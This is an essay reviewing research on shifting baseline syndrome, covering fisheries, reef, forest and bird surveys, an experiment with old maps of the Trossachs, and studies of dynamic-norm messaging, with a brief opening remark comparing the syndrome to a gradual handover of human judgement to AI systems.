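# Whether Exposure to Historical Records Corrects Shifted Expectations

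## What is a shifted expectation, and what would correct it?

Shifting baseline syndrome is the gradual lowering of what people accept as normal because they lack experience, memory or knowledge of earlier conditions. A baseline is the past or present state against which a person or institution judges whether things have got better or worse. The idea comes from fisheries science, and most research on it concerns the natural environment, including fish, forests, birds, water and weather. If people have come to accept a loss as normal, does showing them the past correct their expectations? The question now also arises for human decision-making. A slow transfer of judgement to AI systems, part of what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, could come to look normal in the same way. It is unclear whether a record of how people made decisions beforehand would prevent that.

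### Pauly's diagnosis and his remedy

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named the syndrome in a short 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each scientist in his field takes the size and species mix of the stocks at the start of their career as the baseline and measures later change against it. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and does the same. Even if every scientist measures accurately, the profession gets used to the disappearance of species and uses the wrong reference points for estimating the losses from overfishing or deciding how far a stock should recover.

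Suppose a stock starts at 100 and falls by 2% a year for 100 years. Four scientists follow it one after another, each for 25 years.

| Career | Stock at start | Stock at end | Loss within the career | Loss since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–25 | 100 | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| Years 25–50 | 60 | 36 | 40% | 64% |
| Years 50–75 | 36 | 22 | 40% | 78% |
| Years 75–100 | 22 | 13 | 40% | 87% |

A 40% decline is serious, and each of the four scientists would presumably say so. But the one who retires in year 100 and campaigns to restore the stock to its year-75 level is aiming for 22% of what the sea once held, and if the campaign succeeds, it will look like a full recovery.

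Pauly's remedy was to bring old observations into fisheries science, including those his colleagues dismissed as anecdotes. He gave the example of a colleague's grandfather who complained in the 1920s that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Nobody was counting tuna there at the time, but the complaint is evidence that they were present. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly says that many fisheries scientists still regard information about the past as anecdotal.

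The remedy is to supply missing information, which is reasonable for Pauly's original audience. A scientist who accepts an earlier figure can put it into a stock model and revise the estimate of the loss. Fishers, voters and ministers don't use such models. Whether an old map or catch record influences them depends on psychology and politics, which a one-page essay on fisheries could not be expected to settle.

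The records can also be skewed. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares several centuries of written accounts of climate extremes with natural proxies, which are traces that no human observer produced. The two differ systematically, in a way consistent with chroniclers judging each drought or flood against the ones they remembered. Chroniclers also tended to record anomalies and leave out the ordinary years needed to establish a baseline.

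### Four ways of being wrong about the past

Pauly had in mind people who never saw the earlier state. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Sarah Papworth and colleagues call this generational amnesia, which arises because each generation starts from the conditions of its own youth and does not learn of earlier ones. They distinguish it from three other cases that can sound much the same in an interview. In personal amnesia, someone who lived through different conditions forgets them and comes to believe that things were always as they are now. In change blindness, people fail to notice the change. In a memory illusion, people remember a change that did not happen, or get its size or timing wrong.

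A retired fisherman who says the catch is about what it always was may have forgotten the big years, or may never have noticed the decline as it happened. A researcher cannot tell which from the answer alone. Telling an accurate account from an exaggerated one also requires independent data on the fish, so Papworth and colleagues insisted on comparing what people report with what happened.

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Someone with generational amnesia needs information, while someone with personal amnesia needs a reminder. For someone with a memory illusion, an accurate record shows that the loss was smaller than they thought. Correcting their expectation therefore means lowering it, which is the opposite of what conservationists usually hope for.

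Baselines can also mislead during a recovery. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, studied a new district of Harbin in north-eastern China. According to official documents, the river there had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 56 in 1990, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. A resident who arrived in 2000 has seen the number nearly double, and may not know that it is still 15 below its 1970s level. The researchers surveyed 1,018 local people and checked their answers against measurements. In most cases, direct contact with nature had not given people an accurate picture, though interest in local nature and longer visits were associated with better understanding.

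### How well established is the shift?

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the widest survey of the evidence. It covers 73 quantitative studies, from 30 countries, that related people's age or experience to their view of the environment. The studies contained 77 separate measures, 13 of them unclear or conflicting. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 (86%) of the 64 measures with a clear direction, and younger people held it in the other nine. The pattern was strongest for fisheries and other depleted resources, at 22 of 23, and weaker for climate, at 24 of 31.

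Chance is a poor explanation for such a lopsided count. But Soga and Gaston could not run a meta-analysis because the studies were too different, so they counted only the direction of each measure's difference, regardless of its size, its statistical significance or the sample size. The sizes varied widely. In one Alaskan study the share of people who perceived worsening water quality and availability was over 70% lower in the younger generations than in the older ones, while studies elsewhere found almost no gap. The studies averaged 2.0 on a five-point quality scale. About four-fifths of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who live directly off natural resources, so the count is weaker evidence about city dwellers or officials. Soga and Gaston also suspect that some fisheries studies that found no age effect were never published.

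Some of the studies asked people what condition they considered normal or healthy. Others asked how much things had changed, which Soga and Gaston accept as a more indirect sign of a baseline. In the stock that loses 2% a year, a fisher with five years at sea has seen a fall of about 10%, and one with 40 years has seen a fall of about 55%. Even if both reported these falls accurately, the study would record a large age gap. That gap would show that the older fisher's knowledge has not reached the younger one, but not that the younger one would accept a smaller stock.

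Older people may also exaggerate the decline. Soga and Gaston think this is unlikely to have had much effect, since nearly all the studies took place where the environment really had got worse. This seems to show that older people didn't invent the decline, but it is less convincing on whether they exaggerated it, because most of the studies lacked the historical data needed to check.

Studies that do have such data give more mixed results. In *Why do people misperceive long-term environmental change?*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues asked 311 people with ties to Germany's Black Forest how 18 kinds of tree and bird had changed since the respondents turned 18, and compared each answer with forestry statistics and bird records for the same years. Only 34% of the answers were right. In about 30% of cases people saw no change where there had been one, and in about 27% they noticed a change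 but got its size or direction wrong. (The paper's text gives 22% for this last group, which does not match its own count of 1,110 answers out of 4,095.) Age made very little difference. People were better at spotting declines than increases, which does not fit a simple account in which losses are what people miss. The respondents were volunteers, many of them probably keener on nature than their neighbours. The study covered only change within a person's adult life, so it bears on personal amnesia and change blindness but not on generational amnesia.

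*Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample from Brazil. The researchers interviewed more than 200 residents of two rural communities in Pernambuco, one beside a badly degraded forest and the other beside a guarded forest fragment. Residents said whether ten native medicinal trees had become more or less available since they were children or first encountered the trees. The researchers expected the perceptions of old and young to differ, particularly beside the degraded forest, but they were fairly stable across age groups. A study of two communities cannot overturn a review of 73 studies, but it suggests that the shift is a tendency that local conditions can weaken or perhaps prevent.

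The largest gap in this literature is the lack of studies that track expectations over time. Every study in Soga and Gaston's review questioned people of different ages at a single moment. If the young expect less than the old in such a study, the population's baseline may be falling, or the young may always have expected less for some other reason while the average stayed the same. Telling these apart requires repeating the survey over a span of years, ideally with the same people. The newer surveys from Harbin, Pernambuco and the Black Forest do not do this either.

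A study of weather comes closest to tracking expectations as they shift. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual. But when a county had the same unusual cold for several years, this increase shrank, and after about five years it disappeared. The response to unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The pattern fits a baseline based on the weather two to eight years earlier, with the weather two to four years earlier counting most.

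This is much faster than generational turnover. If people judged the declining fish stock over a similar window, they would perceive a loss of roughly 10% or less at any moment, whether in year 15 or year 100. Nobody has shown that people judge fish stocks this way, and they don't encounter cod daily as they do weather.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures worsened it, and still did after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the heat or cold. So people still minded the conditions even though they no longer found them worth a comment. The unit of analysis is the county, not the person, and a remark on Twitter is only a rough stand-in for an expectation. Still, the difference between what people notice and what hurts them is a good reason not to treat "the baseline" as a single quantity.

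### Five things a record might change

A historical record here is any evidence of past conditions that one can show to people who did not live through them, such as a map, a photograph, a data series or a written account. Asking whether a record "works" is too vague, because it might change at least five things. Suppose a young fisher sees a century-old survey of her fishing ground for the first time.

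1. Her belief about the past: she now thinks the stock was once several times larger.
2. Her judgement of the present: she now calls today's stock depleted, where before she called it healthy.
3. Her standard: she now thinks a well-run fishery ought to hold more fish than it did when she started.
4. Her choice: she votes for a lower quota, or gives up some income so that the stock can recover.
5. Persistence: years later the change is still there, although she has spent every working day looking at the depleted stock.

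A record corrects a shifted expectation when it changes one or more of these. A record is a working anchor if it keeps influencing standards or decisions while conditions continue to change.

Success at one point in the list does not carry over to the next. Historical records may not even change the belief. Soga and Gaston's earlier review, *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), describes the lack of historical data as arguably the fundamental driver of the problem, but concedes that very good evidence has not always convinced people of historical trends. If the fisher does accept the old figure, she may treat it as a fact about her great-grandfather's time and keep judging this season by the last few. Americans have temperature records, yet the temperatures they found worth mentioning still depended on recent years.

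Even when people agree on how the present compares with the past, data can't settle what standard they should set. A fisher may agree that the sea has far fewer fish than it once did and still think a century of cheap food was worth the loss. Soga and Gaston say that there is no single correct baseline to aim for. They also describe a case from north-central Arizona, where decades of putting out fires had made the pine forests unusually dense. Rural residents, who lived closest to the trees, were less willing than others to accept thinning and controlled burning. The researchers who surveyed them inferred that people used to a dense forest had trouble seeing a thinned one as healthy. Those residents could learn from a photograph of the old open woodland what used to stand there, but they would not have to want it back.

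Changing a person's standard may not change their decisions, because decisions involve trade-offs and other people have a say in them. Any change may also fade. Questioning people minutes after showing them a photograph can't show whether the effect will last into the following year, and Soga and Gaston warn in their 2024 review that the effect of information is often short-lived.

The evidence on prevalence is limited because many of the 77 measures in that review concern how much change people think there has been, which falls under belief about the past in the list. The syndrome became famous because of a worry about standards and choices, such as quotas set too high and recovery targets set at 22% of the original stock. A record could close the age gap found with those measures without changing the quota.

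## Do people who know more about the past expect more?

If people accept a loss because they don't know about it, those who do know should expect more of the present and be willing to give up more to restore what was lost. A handful of surveys and interview studies allow a rough check.

### Noticing a decline and paying to reverse it

In the winter of 2014–15, McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues surveyed 422 residents of Okinawa, Japan, online for *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation* (2018). They wanted to measure willingness to pay, the most a person says they would pay for a change, which economists use to measure how much the person values it. Respondents chose repeatedly among three futures for the coast, each with a price. Two included protected areas. The third was the status quo option, leaving things as they are, and the researchers told everyone that under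 it fish catches and coral would fall by 15% over ten years.

The researchers used these choices to estimate how much people would pay for a protected area that raised fish catches and coral by 30% and cut coastal development by 30%. The estimate was $256.80 a year for people who had perceived a decline in the reefs and $102.50 for the rest.

McClenachan and colleagues call the first group's perceptions accurate, but they did not check anyone's answers against reef data. They asked respondents how coral abundance, fish abundance, fish diversity and fish size had changed over the past ten years. Respondents counted as perceiving a decline if they said that none of the four had increased and that either at least one had decreased significantly or at least two had decreased. About 67% met this test. Coral reefs have declined widely, so the label is reasonable, but someone who greatly exaggerated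 the decline would also have passed. Ten years is well within an adult's memory, so the survey mostly measures whether people noticed recent change and only loosely measures their knowledge of history.

The two groups' dollar figures, weighted by group size, average about $206 a year, but the researchers' estimate for the whole sample is $164, with a 95% confidence interval of $132 to $196. These estimates come from different versions of the statistical model, so the direction of the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than its size.

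The researchers suggest that people who notice a loss would pay more because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Someone who remembers more coral would see a protected area as restoring something lost, while someone who doesn't would see it as a bonus. This is plausible, and people who saw a decline did value extra coral more. But most of the difference in what people would pay came from the amount they would pay to have a protected area at all, regardless of how much fish or coral it would provide. That fits general support for conservation at least as well as it fits a wish to restore a remembered reef.

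### When the knowledge is inherited

The Okinawans were reporting changes they had seen. Hearing about the past from elders is closer to reading a historical record. *Fisher and diver perceptions of coral reef degradation* (Johnson and Jackson, 2015) provides the best natural comparison. In 2009 and 2010, Johnson interviewed 177 fishers and 211 professional scuba divers on Curaçao and Bonaire, two Caribbean islands where fish and corals had declined greatly over a few decades. Only 18% of the fishers were the first in their family to fish, whereas 69% of the divers were the first in theirs to dive.

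Johnson and Jackson gave each person a baseline score from 0 to 7, with higher scores for answers that showed more awareness of the decline. Fishers averaged 5.02 and divers 3.22. About 89% of fishers said they caught fewer fish than earlier generations had, and this hardly varied with age or experience. A 15-year-old fisher said that people used to show the size of a fish by holding one hand at shoulder height above the ground, but now they hold their hands apart. He was presumably repeating what older fishers had told him.

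The divers had noticed the decline too. Of those with at least five years on their island, 81% said the reefs' health had worsened over the previous five years. Yet 81% of all divers rated the local reefs as average or better compared with how they thought a healthy reef should look. One would expect this combination if their idea of a healthy reef came from reefs already in decline.

Lovell, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation*, later wrote that the fishers' baselines had not shifted because stories of plentiful catches had passed down through their communities. That is stated more firmly than the original evidence allows. Johnson and Jackson inferred an oral history from the fishers' long family lines, and did not measure who had heard which stories. The two groups also differ in other ways:

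- The fishers were older, at 49 on average against 37, and had 37 years of experience against 15.
- Most fishers were Black and Antillean, while most divers were white and foreign.
- A fisher's income depends directly on the catch, whereas a diver has a commercial reason to call the reef healthy.

The agreement between young and old fishers is harder to explain away, because young fishers have no long memory to draw on. The two groups agreed in comparisons with earlier generations, where stories would matter most, but younger fishers were less likely to report a decline over the last five years.

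The higher baseline did not bring more support for protection. Of 21 restrictions on fishing and diving, fishers supported 46.5% on average and divers 72.5%. Only 2% of fishers would accept a limit on the number of fishers. Just 11% said their own fishing would reduce next year's fish, and they tended to blame the climate, currents or industrial boats offshore. They also had few other ways to earn a living. Still, 71% wanted more management of fishing in general. Whether people accept a particular restriction seems to depend on who they think caused the loss and who would bear the burden, as well as on what they know about the past.

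Comparing fishers with one another would avoid some of these differences between the groups. Johnson and Jackson report such a comparison, in which Bonaire fishers with lower baseline scores supported more restrictions. But one part of the paper treats a low score as a sign of less awareness and another treats it as a sign of more, so it is unclear whether the more aware fishers supported more restrictions or fewer.

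### Which past people want back

In *Forgotten whales, fading codfish*, McClenachan and Neal (2023) asked 23 active Maine lobster fishers when the nearshore Gulf of Maine had been "natural", how common six kinds of animal were then, and how common they should be in future. The median fisher chose a date 11 years before their own career began, and only 9% chose a date before 1900.

| Animal | Fishers who thought there were more in the past | Fishers who wanted more in future |
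|---|---|---|
| Herring | 90% | 94% |
| Cod | 82% | 86% |
| Halibut | 42% | 56% |
| Whales | 32% | 20% |
| Alewives (a river-spawning fish used as lobster bait) | 31% | 87% |
| Lobster | 0% | 13% |

Cod and herring had supported local fisheries within most of the fishers' lifetimes, and the fishers wanted them back. Halibut had crashed in the 19th century, and whalers had made whales rare by the 18th. On average, the fishers thought halibut and whales had been only slightly more common in the past, and they wanted only slightly more of them. Only one of the 23 fishers had ever seen a right whale, and several resented federal rules to protect right whales from lobster gear because they believed the animals did not come inshore. Yet whalers killed at least 2,500 right whales in coastal waters between Delaware and Maine from 1696 to 1734. Showing the fishers records of that hunt could at least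 correct this belief, whatever they then decided about the rules.

Lobster was an exception, because most fishers (91%) knew that there had been fewer lobsters in the past, yet none wanted fewer in future. Nobody wanted fewer of any of the six animals. The fishers seem to have used the past as a standard when that meant wanting more animals, but not when it meant wanting fewer of those they live on. One young fisher thought cod were an important part of the Gulf but would not want anything that hurt lobster, which cod eat.

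McClenachan and Neal compared 23 people's average view of the past with their average wish for the future, and found no significant difference for four of the six animals. They conclude that people's idea of the natural sea determined the future they wanted for most of the animals, but their test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. With so few people, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the averages match. Even if they do match, that doesn't show that the fishers who remembered the most cod were the ones who wanted the most cod.

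### Does the caring come first?

Two larger surveys say more about who knows the past. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, compared 330 people's perceptions of ten British bird species with long-term survey data. Older people's perceptions agreed with the data better than younger people's did, and older people saw a greater need for conservation for three declining species. This fits the idea that knowledge raises concern, though what it directly links to concern is age. (Experience made no detectable difference to the targets that managers of British nature reserves had in mind, as Jones (2021) reports in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*.)

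Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that accurate knowledge of bird trends was more closely linked to the ability to recognise birds by sight than to age. People said they had this knowledge from personal experience or from books. The article presents this as a hopeful sign that the young can learn what they never saw. That may be true, but people who can identify birds by sight and read books about them were probably already interested in birds.

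Gao and colleagues' study in Harbin has the same difficulty, because it tested what people knew but did not ask how much recovery they expected. It therefore does not show that knowing more about the past made people want more for the river. After 42 interviews, the researchers surveyed local residents, including 14 questions about the area before and after its redevelopment. Education and how long a person had known the place predicted the number of correct answers, but age did not. Arriving ten years earlier went with about 19% more correct answers. Each step up a five-point scale of interest in visiting nature went with about 11% more correct answers about the past.

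Second-hand information also appears to mislead some people. In Gao and colleagues' final models, television viewers gave about 8% fewer correct answers about the past, while printed media and websites showed no such link. One interviewee had learned from television that the river had never been seriously polluted this century, which was false. Lovell and colleagues found a related error when they interviewed 40 fishers and divers on Montserrat, Antigua and Barbuda. Half said that sea turtles were increasing, and many credited recent conservation laws. The laws were between 3 and 14 years old, but these turtles take 35 to 50 years to produce a new generation. Lovell and colleagues call this a policy placebo effect.

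The causation could run the other way, so none of this shows that exposure to the past raises expectations. People who care about a reef pay attention to it, read about it and ask older people about its past. They may also base their answers to survey questions about the reef's past on their general worry about the environment, without knowing much about the reef. In either case, knowledge and concern would be correlated even if knowledge had no effect.

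A hypothetical example shows how large a gap could arise in this way. Suppose half of 1,000 residents are keen on the sea. They would pay $350 a year to protect it and the others would pay $60, whatever they believe about its past. The keen residents are also more likely to have noticed a decline.

| | Would pay per year | Noticed a decline | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen on the sea | $350 | 450 people | 50 people |
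| Others | $60 | 220 people | 280 people |
| Average payment | | $255 | $104 |

In this hypothetical case, 67% have noticed a decline, as in Okinawa, and the gap in payment is almost the same as the real one, but telling the other 330 people about the decline would not raise any more money. Nobody knows whether Okinawa is like this. The survey can't rule it out, and the flat premium for having any protected area at all is roughly what one would expect if it were.

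Adjusting for age, income and place would help account for some of the other differences between groups, but it is hard to adjust for how much someone cares. Even if knowledge does raise expectations in these cases, most of that knowledge came from years on the water or from family and neighbours, and a stranger's photograph or a graph of old catches might have much less influence.

The effect on society as a whole is even harder to measure. Thurstan (2022), in *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions*, wrote that the extent to which knowledge of past change had challenged society's expectations of a healthy sea "has yet to be quantified". She thought growing interest in shifting baselines among researchers and the popular media suggested some influence, but nobody knew how many fishers, managers or policymakers had heard of the idea, or whether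 it affected their decisions.

No one appears to have supplied the missing figure since. In 2024 Soga and Gaston could not give an overall figure for the size of the shift, let alone for how much of it historical knowledge reverses, and in 2025 Gao and colleagues were still calling for research on interventions. Randomised tests can answer the easier question of how seeing a record affects people, because chance decides who sees it.

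## Does seeing how things used to be make people want them back?

People who restore ecosystems often assume that seeing how things used to be makes people want them back. In *Turning a lost reef ecosystem into a national restoration program*, Australian shellfish researchers recommend ecological history as a source of stories, old photographs and maps that can interest even people who pay little attention to the environment. Hanley, Ready and colleagues (2008) came closest to testing this assumption directly, with an experiment in two British national parks. They describe it in *The impacts of knowledge of the past on preferences for future landscape change*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2009.

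### Old maps of the Trossachs

In July and August 2005, interviewers questioned 504 people in Loch Lomond and the Trossachs National Park in central Scotland. Half were residents and half were visitors. A quarter of the sample saw a map of the area's woods in the 1750s, a quarter saw one from the 1890s, a quarter saw both and a quarter saw neither. With each old map, the interviewer read out a description of the woods from around that time.

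Everyone then learned how much woodland the park has today. They chose among three options for the next 20 years: felling some of the evergreen plantations, planting more trees (mainly broadleaved ones, such as oak and ash), or making no change.

Hanley and colleagues call this a split-sample design but do not say how interviewers decided who saw which map. If the maps were assigned at random, as is usual, people who care about woods should be spread evenly across the four groups. That would avoid the main uncertainty in the Okinawa survey, where people who had noticed a decline may have already cared more about the sea.

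The table gives the share of people choosing each option, as predicted by the researchers' statistical model. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of those who wanted a change wanted planting.

| | Felling | No change | Planting | Planting, among those wanting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors, no old map | 12.8% | 21.3% | 66.0% | 84% |
| Visitors, 1750s map | 7.7% | 15.6% | 76.7% | 91% |
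| Visitors, 1890s map | 13.2% | 10.2% | 76.6% | 85% |
| Visitors, both maps | 7.0% | 17.5% | 75.6% | 92% |
| Residents, no old map | 35.3% | 21.0% | 43.7% | 55% |
| Residents, 1750s map | 24.4% | 17.6% | 58.0% | 70% |
| Residents, 1890s map | 37.5% | 10.4% | 52.1% | 58% |
| Residents, both maps | 22.2% | 20.0% | 57.8% | 72% |

In every group that saw an old map, fewer people wanted no change. The 1890s map on its own had the largest effect, cutting the share from 21% to 10%. About 126 people saw each combination, so that is a difference of roughly 14 people. The overall effect of the maps was statistically significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly.

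The researchers used a multinomial logit model, which gives each option a score and fixes the score for no change at zero. The odds of planting over no change are the probability of choosing planting divided by the probability of choosing no change. In this model:

odds of planting over no change = e^(score for planting)

The 1890s map added 0.882 to the score for planting, which multiplied the odds by e^0.882, or about 2.4. In the table, visitors' odds were 3.1 (66.0/21.3) without a map and 7.5 (76.6/10.2) with the 1890s map, also a ratio of about 2.4. The standard error of 0.354 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 4.8 for the multiplier, so the map's true effect could be slight or very large.

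Among residents who saw both maps, support for felling fell by 13 percentage points and support for planting rose by 14, while the share wanting no change barely moved, from 21.0% to 20.0%. The model assumes that a map changes residents' and visitors' scores by the same amount, and the researchers found no significant difference when they checked. Residents' "no change" figures look different from visitors' because more residents favoured felling to begin with.

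The researchers also asked people who wanted a change how much they would pay for it, through council tax for residents and parking fees for visitors. They detected no effect of historical information on these amounts, but the groups were so small that this is weak evidence that there was none. They add that the average payment is hard to interpret. A map that persuades lukewarm people to support planting could lower the average, even if nobody values planting any less than before.

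### Two travellers in the Lake District

In the Lake District, in north-west England, 502 people took part in a similar experiment that used travel writing instead of maps. Daniel Defoe, who visited in 1722, called the country "barren and wild, of no use or advantage either to man or beast". The naturalist Thomas Pennant went there 50 years later and admired the bays, the wooded slopes and the snow on the fells. A quarter of the sample received Defoe's account, a quarter Pennant's, a quarter both and a quarter neither.

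Among visitors, the predicted share wanting no change was 40.3% with neither account, 35.9% with Pennant's, 31.7% with Defoe's and 32.4% with both. The pattern resembles the one in the Trossachs, but the overall effect was not statistically significant. A narrower test of whether receiving Defoe's account made a difference was significant only at the 10% level. Hanley and colleagues conclude that in both parks, learning about the past reduced the wish to keep the landscape as it is. The Trossachs results support this, but the Lake District results are at most suggestive.

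The interview script also contained an error. Interviewers told people that woodland covered about a third of the Lake District and that felling would leave about 20%, but elsewhere in the paper the researchers put the true figure at 12%. Every group heard the same script, so the error should not bias the comparison between them, but it makes it harder to know what people thought they were choosing.

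If the Lake District effect is real, it is hard to explain as a longing for the past, because Defoe hated the place and his account had a larger effect than Pennant's.

### Drawn back to the past or loosened from the present?

Seeing a historical record could reduce people's wish to keep things as they are in two ways. It could show them something from the past that they would like to have again. It could also make them less attached to the present without making them want the past back. For example, someone who had assumed that the hills always looked like this might learn that they didn't, and become more willing to change them in whatever way she already preferred.

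These explanations predict different results. If the maps made people want the old landscape back, those who wanted a change should have moved towards the option that looked more like it. If the maps only made people less attached to the present landscape, the split between planting and felling should have stayed about the same.

Among people who wanted change, seeing only the 1890s map hardly altered the split between planting and felling. Planting's share went from 84% to 85% among visitors and from 55% to 58% among residents. The odds of choosing felling over no change also roughly doubled, though that estimate is less certain. The map seems to have made people more open to change in either direction. People who saw the 1750s map, alone or with the 1890s map, did shift from felling to planting, and both groups differed significantly from the group that saw only the 1890s map. The description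 of the 1750s mentioned oak, birch and hazel woods, which may have appealed to them.

But neither option would have returned the park to its past state. In the first half of the 20th century, the Forestry Commission, a government body, bought large parts of the Trossachs and planted them mainly with Sitka spruce. Felling would have removed some of the park's evergreens, while planting would have added native trees and left the evergreens standing. Each would have made the park more like its past in one respect. The paper does not state whether the park had more or less woodland in the 1750s and 1890s than it has now. If it had less, as a century of tree planting suggests, people who chose planting were choosing to move the park's woodland area even further from what it had been.

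The experiment can't show whether people wanted the past back. It measured only one of the five things a record might change, people's choice, and that choice was hypothetical. Interviewers did not ask what people now believed about the old woods or whether they thought today's woods were in a poor state, and they did not follow up later.

The idea that old maps loosen people's attachment to the present by showing them that landscapes change also has a problem. If it were right, two old maps should do more than one, but fewer people wanted no change after seeing the 1890s map alone than after seeing both. Hanley and colleagues suggest that the 1750s map may have been harder to read. That could explain why it had less effect by itself, but it explains less well why adding it to the 1890s map reduced the effect. With groups this small, the difference may be partly due to chance. The script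 could also have mattered. With the 1890s map, interviewers quoted an older account that described plantations of beech, lime and chestnut as "beautifying the appearance of the countryside", and some people may have responded to the praise more than to the map.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that people give the present credit for being old. The psychologist Scott Eidelman and his colleagues found that people tend to think better of something the longer it has existed, as the University of Arkansas reports in *Longer is Better?* In one experiment, people preferred an existing university requirement to an alternative, and preferred it more strongly when told it had been in place for longer. A visitor who learns that the spruce plantations are recent might stop giving them this credit. She might also give more credit to the older woods, so the same bias could make her favour the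 past. The bias varies between people. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports that people who readily accept change rated long-standing things less favourably.

### One experiment, and no repeat

Hanley and colleagues' paper has 57 citations in Scopus, a database of academic research. But no one appears to have run a second experiment that randomly varies what people learn about the past of a place or species to see which future they then want for it. This is surprising, because such an experiment would be cheap and conservationists often rely on the answer.

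*The merits of teaching local history*, by Stefaniak, Bilewicz and Lewicka, is the closest related research. It describes two studies of teaching people about the history of where they live, and reports greater attachment to the place and, through that, more civic engagement and social trust. The studies did not test whether anyone wanted to restore an earlier state of the place, and attachment is a poor guide to that. In the British experiment, people who thought the Trossachs particularly special were more likely than others to want no change there, but people who thought the same of the Lake District were less likely to.

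Research on why people misjudge environmental change is just as scarce. Gao and colleagues know of little or no work on the psychological mechanisms, and they warn that without it researchers will find it hard to design remedies that work.

### Following the trend

A record that covers several dates shows the direction of change as well as a past state, and people may respond to that direction. Psychologists who study this distinguish dynamic norms, which are information that a behaviour is becoming more or less common, from static norms, which are information about how common it is now.

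In *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, Sparkman and Walton (2017) studied how people come to abandon an established habit. One example Sparkman gave in a Stanford University article about the research (2017) was smoking in restaurants, which was once commonplace. Most Americans eat a lot of meat, so telling them what most people do gives them no reason to eat less. Sparkman and Walton told some people that a growing number of Americans were trying to eat less meat. In three online experiments, this increased interest in cutting down. In a fourth experiment, they gave a short survey to customers queuing at a café. Of those who read about the growing number, 34% ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of those who read only that some people limit their meat and 21% of a control group.

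Sparkman and Walton attribute part of the effect to "preconformity", in which people adopt a behaviour early because they expect it to become normal. Seeing others change may also lead people to reconsider whatever they thought was stopping them.

Later studies have mostly found much smaller effects. *Shifting norms, static behaviour* (Aldoh, Sparks and Harris, 2024) compared the two kinds of message among 1,294 British people. The message about a trend did no more to change attitudes, interest or intentions, either immediately or over the following week. *A dynamic social norm messaging intervention to reduce meat consumption* (Çoker, Pechey and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar message in 22 restaurants inside a British chain's shops. The message's estimated effect on the share of plant-based dishes sold was almost exactly zero, with a confidence interval of about 1.6 percentage points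 either way.

*Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a blog post by a researcher who reviews ways of reducing meat consumption, collects other trials. In three of four trials by Sparkman and colleagues, vegetarian orders rose by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, though not always significantly, and in the fourth they fell by 3.7 points. Web experiments by Weikertová and colleagues changed people's beliefs about the trend but had a negligible effect on what they wanted to eat.

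Many people may not notice such messages. The post describes a trial in workplace cafeterias that put up banners, posters and floor stickers for eight weeks. Of the 155 customers researchers interviewed, 57% did not remember seeing any of it, and only three could recall the message correctly. Someone who is handed an old map by an interviewer at least looks at it, so these results may understate the effect a record could have in an interview, but they are probably a fair guide to how well a poster of old catches on a harbour wall would work.

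The broadest estimate comes from *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026), a meta-analysis of 79 studies of environmental behaviour. The average correlation between receiving a message about a trend and the outcome ranged from 0.03 to 0.10, which the paper calls very small. If half of all people made a certain choice and half of all people received the message, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of those who received it made the choice, compared with 45% of the rest. A correlation of 0.03 would mean 51.5% compared with 48.5%.

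The maps of the Trossachs were not strictly dynamic norms, because they showed trees rather than what a group of people were doing. But if woodland there had been expanding, people who saw the old maps and chose still more trees were going along with the trend. The experiment can't rule out this third explanation of the result either.

### When a record of decline could speed the decline

Research on dynamic norms implies that conservationists could encourage a decline by showing people a record of it. Most of these studies concern changes that the researchers welcome, and they use the trend to encourage more of the same. A record of decline also shows a trend, but one that conservationists want to stop.

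Suppose that 80% of the farmers in a parish maintained their hedges by hand in 1950, 50% did in 1990 and 20% do today. A conservation group publishes these figures to show what the parish has lost. A young farmer deciding whether to learn the craft could conclude that most farmers once thought it worth doing. She could equally conclude that nobody will be doing it in 20 years, so learning it would waste her time. In that case, the record makes her less likely to learn it than today's figure alone would have. If she decides against it, the next figure will be lower, which may discourage someone else.

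Nobody seems to have tested this with a historical record. Judging by the meta-analysis, any one exposure would usually have a small effect. Messages about avoiding a behaviour worked better than messages about taking one up, and messages about short-term trends worked better than messages about long-term ones. On that basis, a steep fall over the last five years would be riskier to publicise than a slow one since the 1750s.

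The danger that a record of decline will speed the decline is greatest when the record concerns what people do. People can give up a craft, a language or a habit of careful fishing partly because they see others doing so, whereas cod numbers don't fall for that reason. Even then, several things could prevent the record from having this effect.

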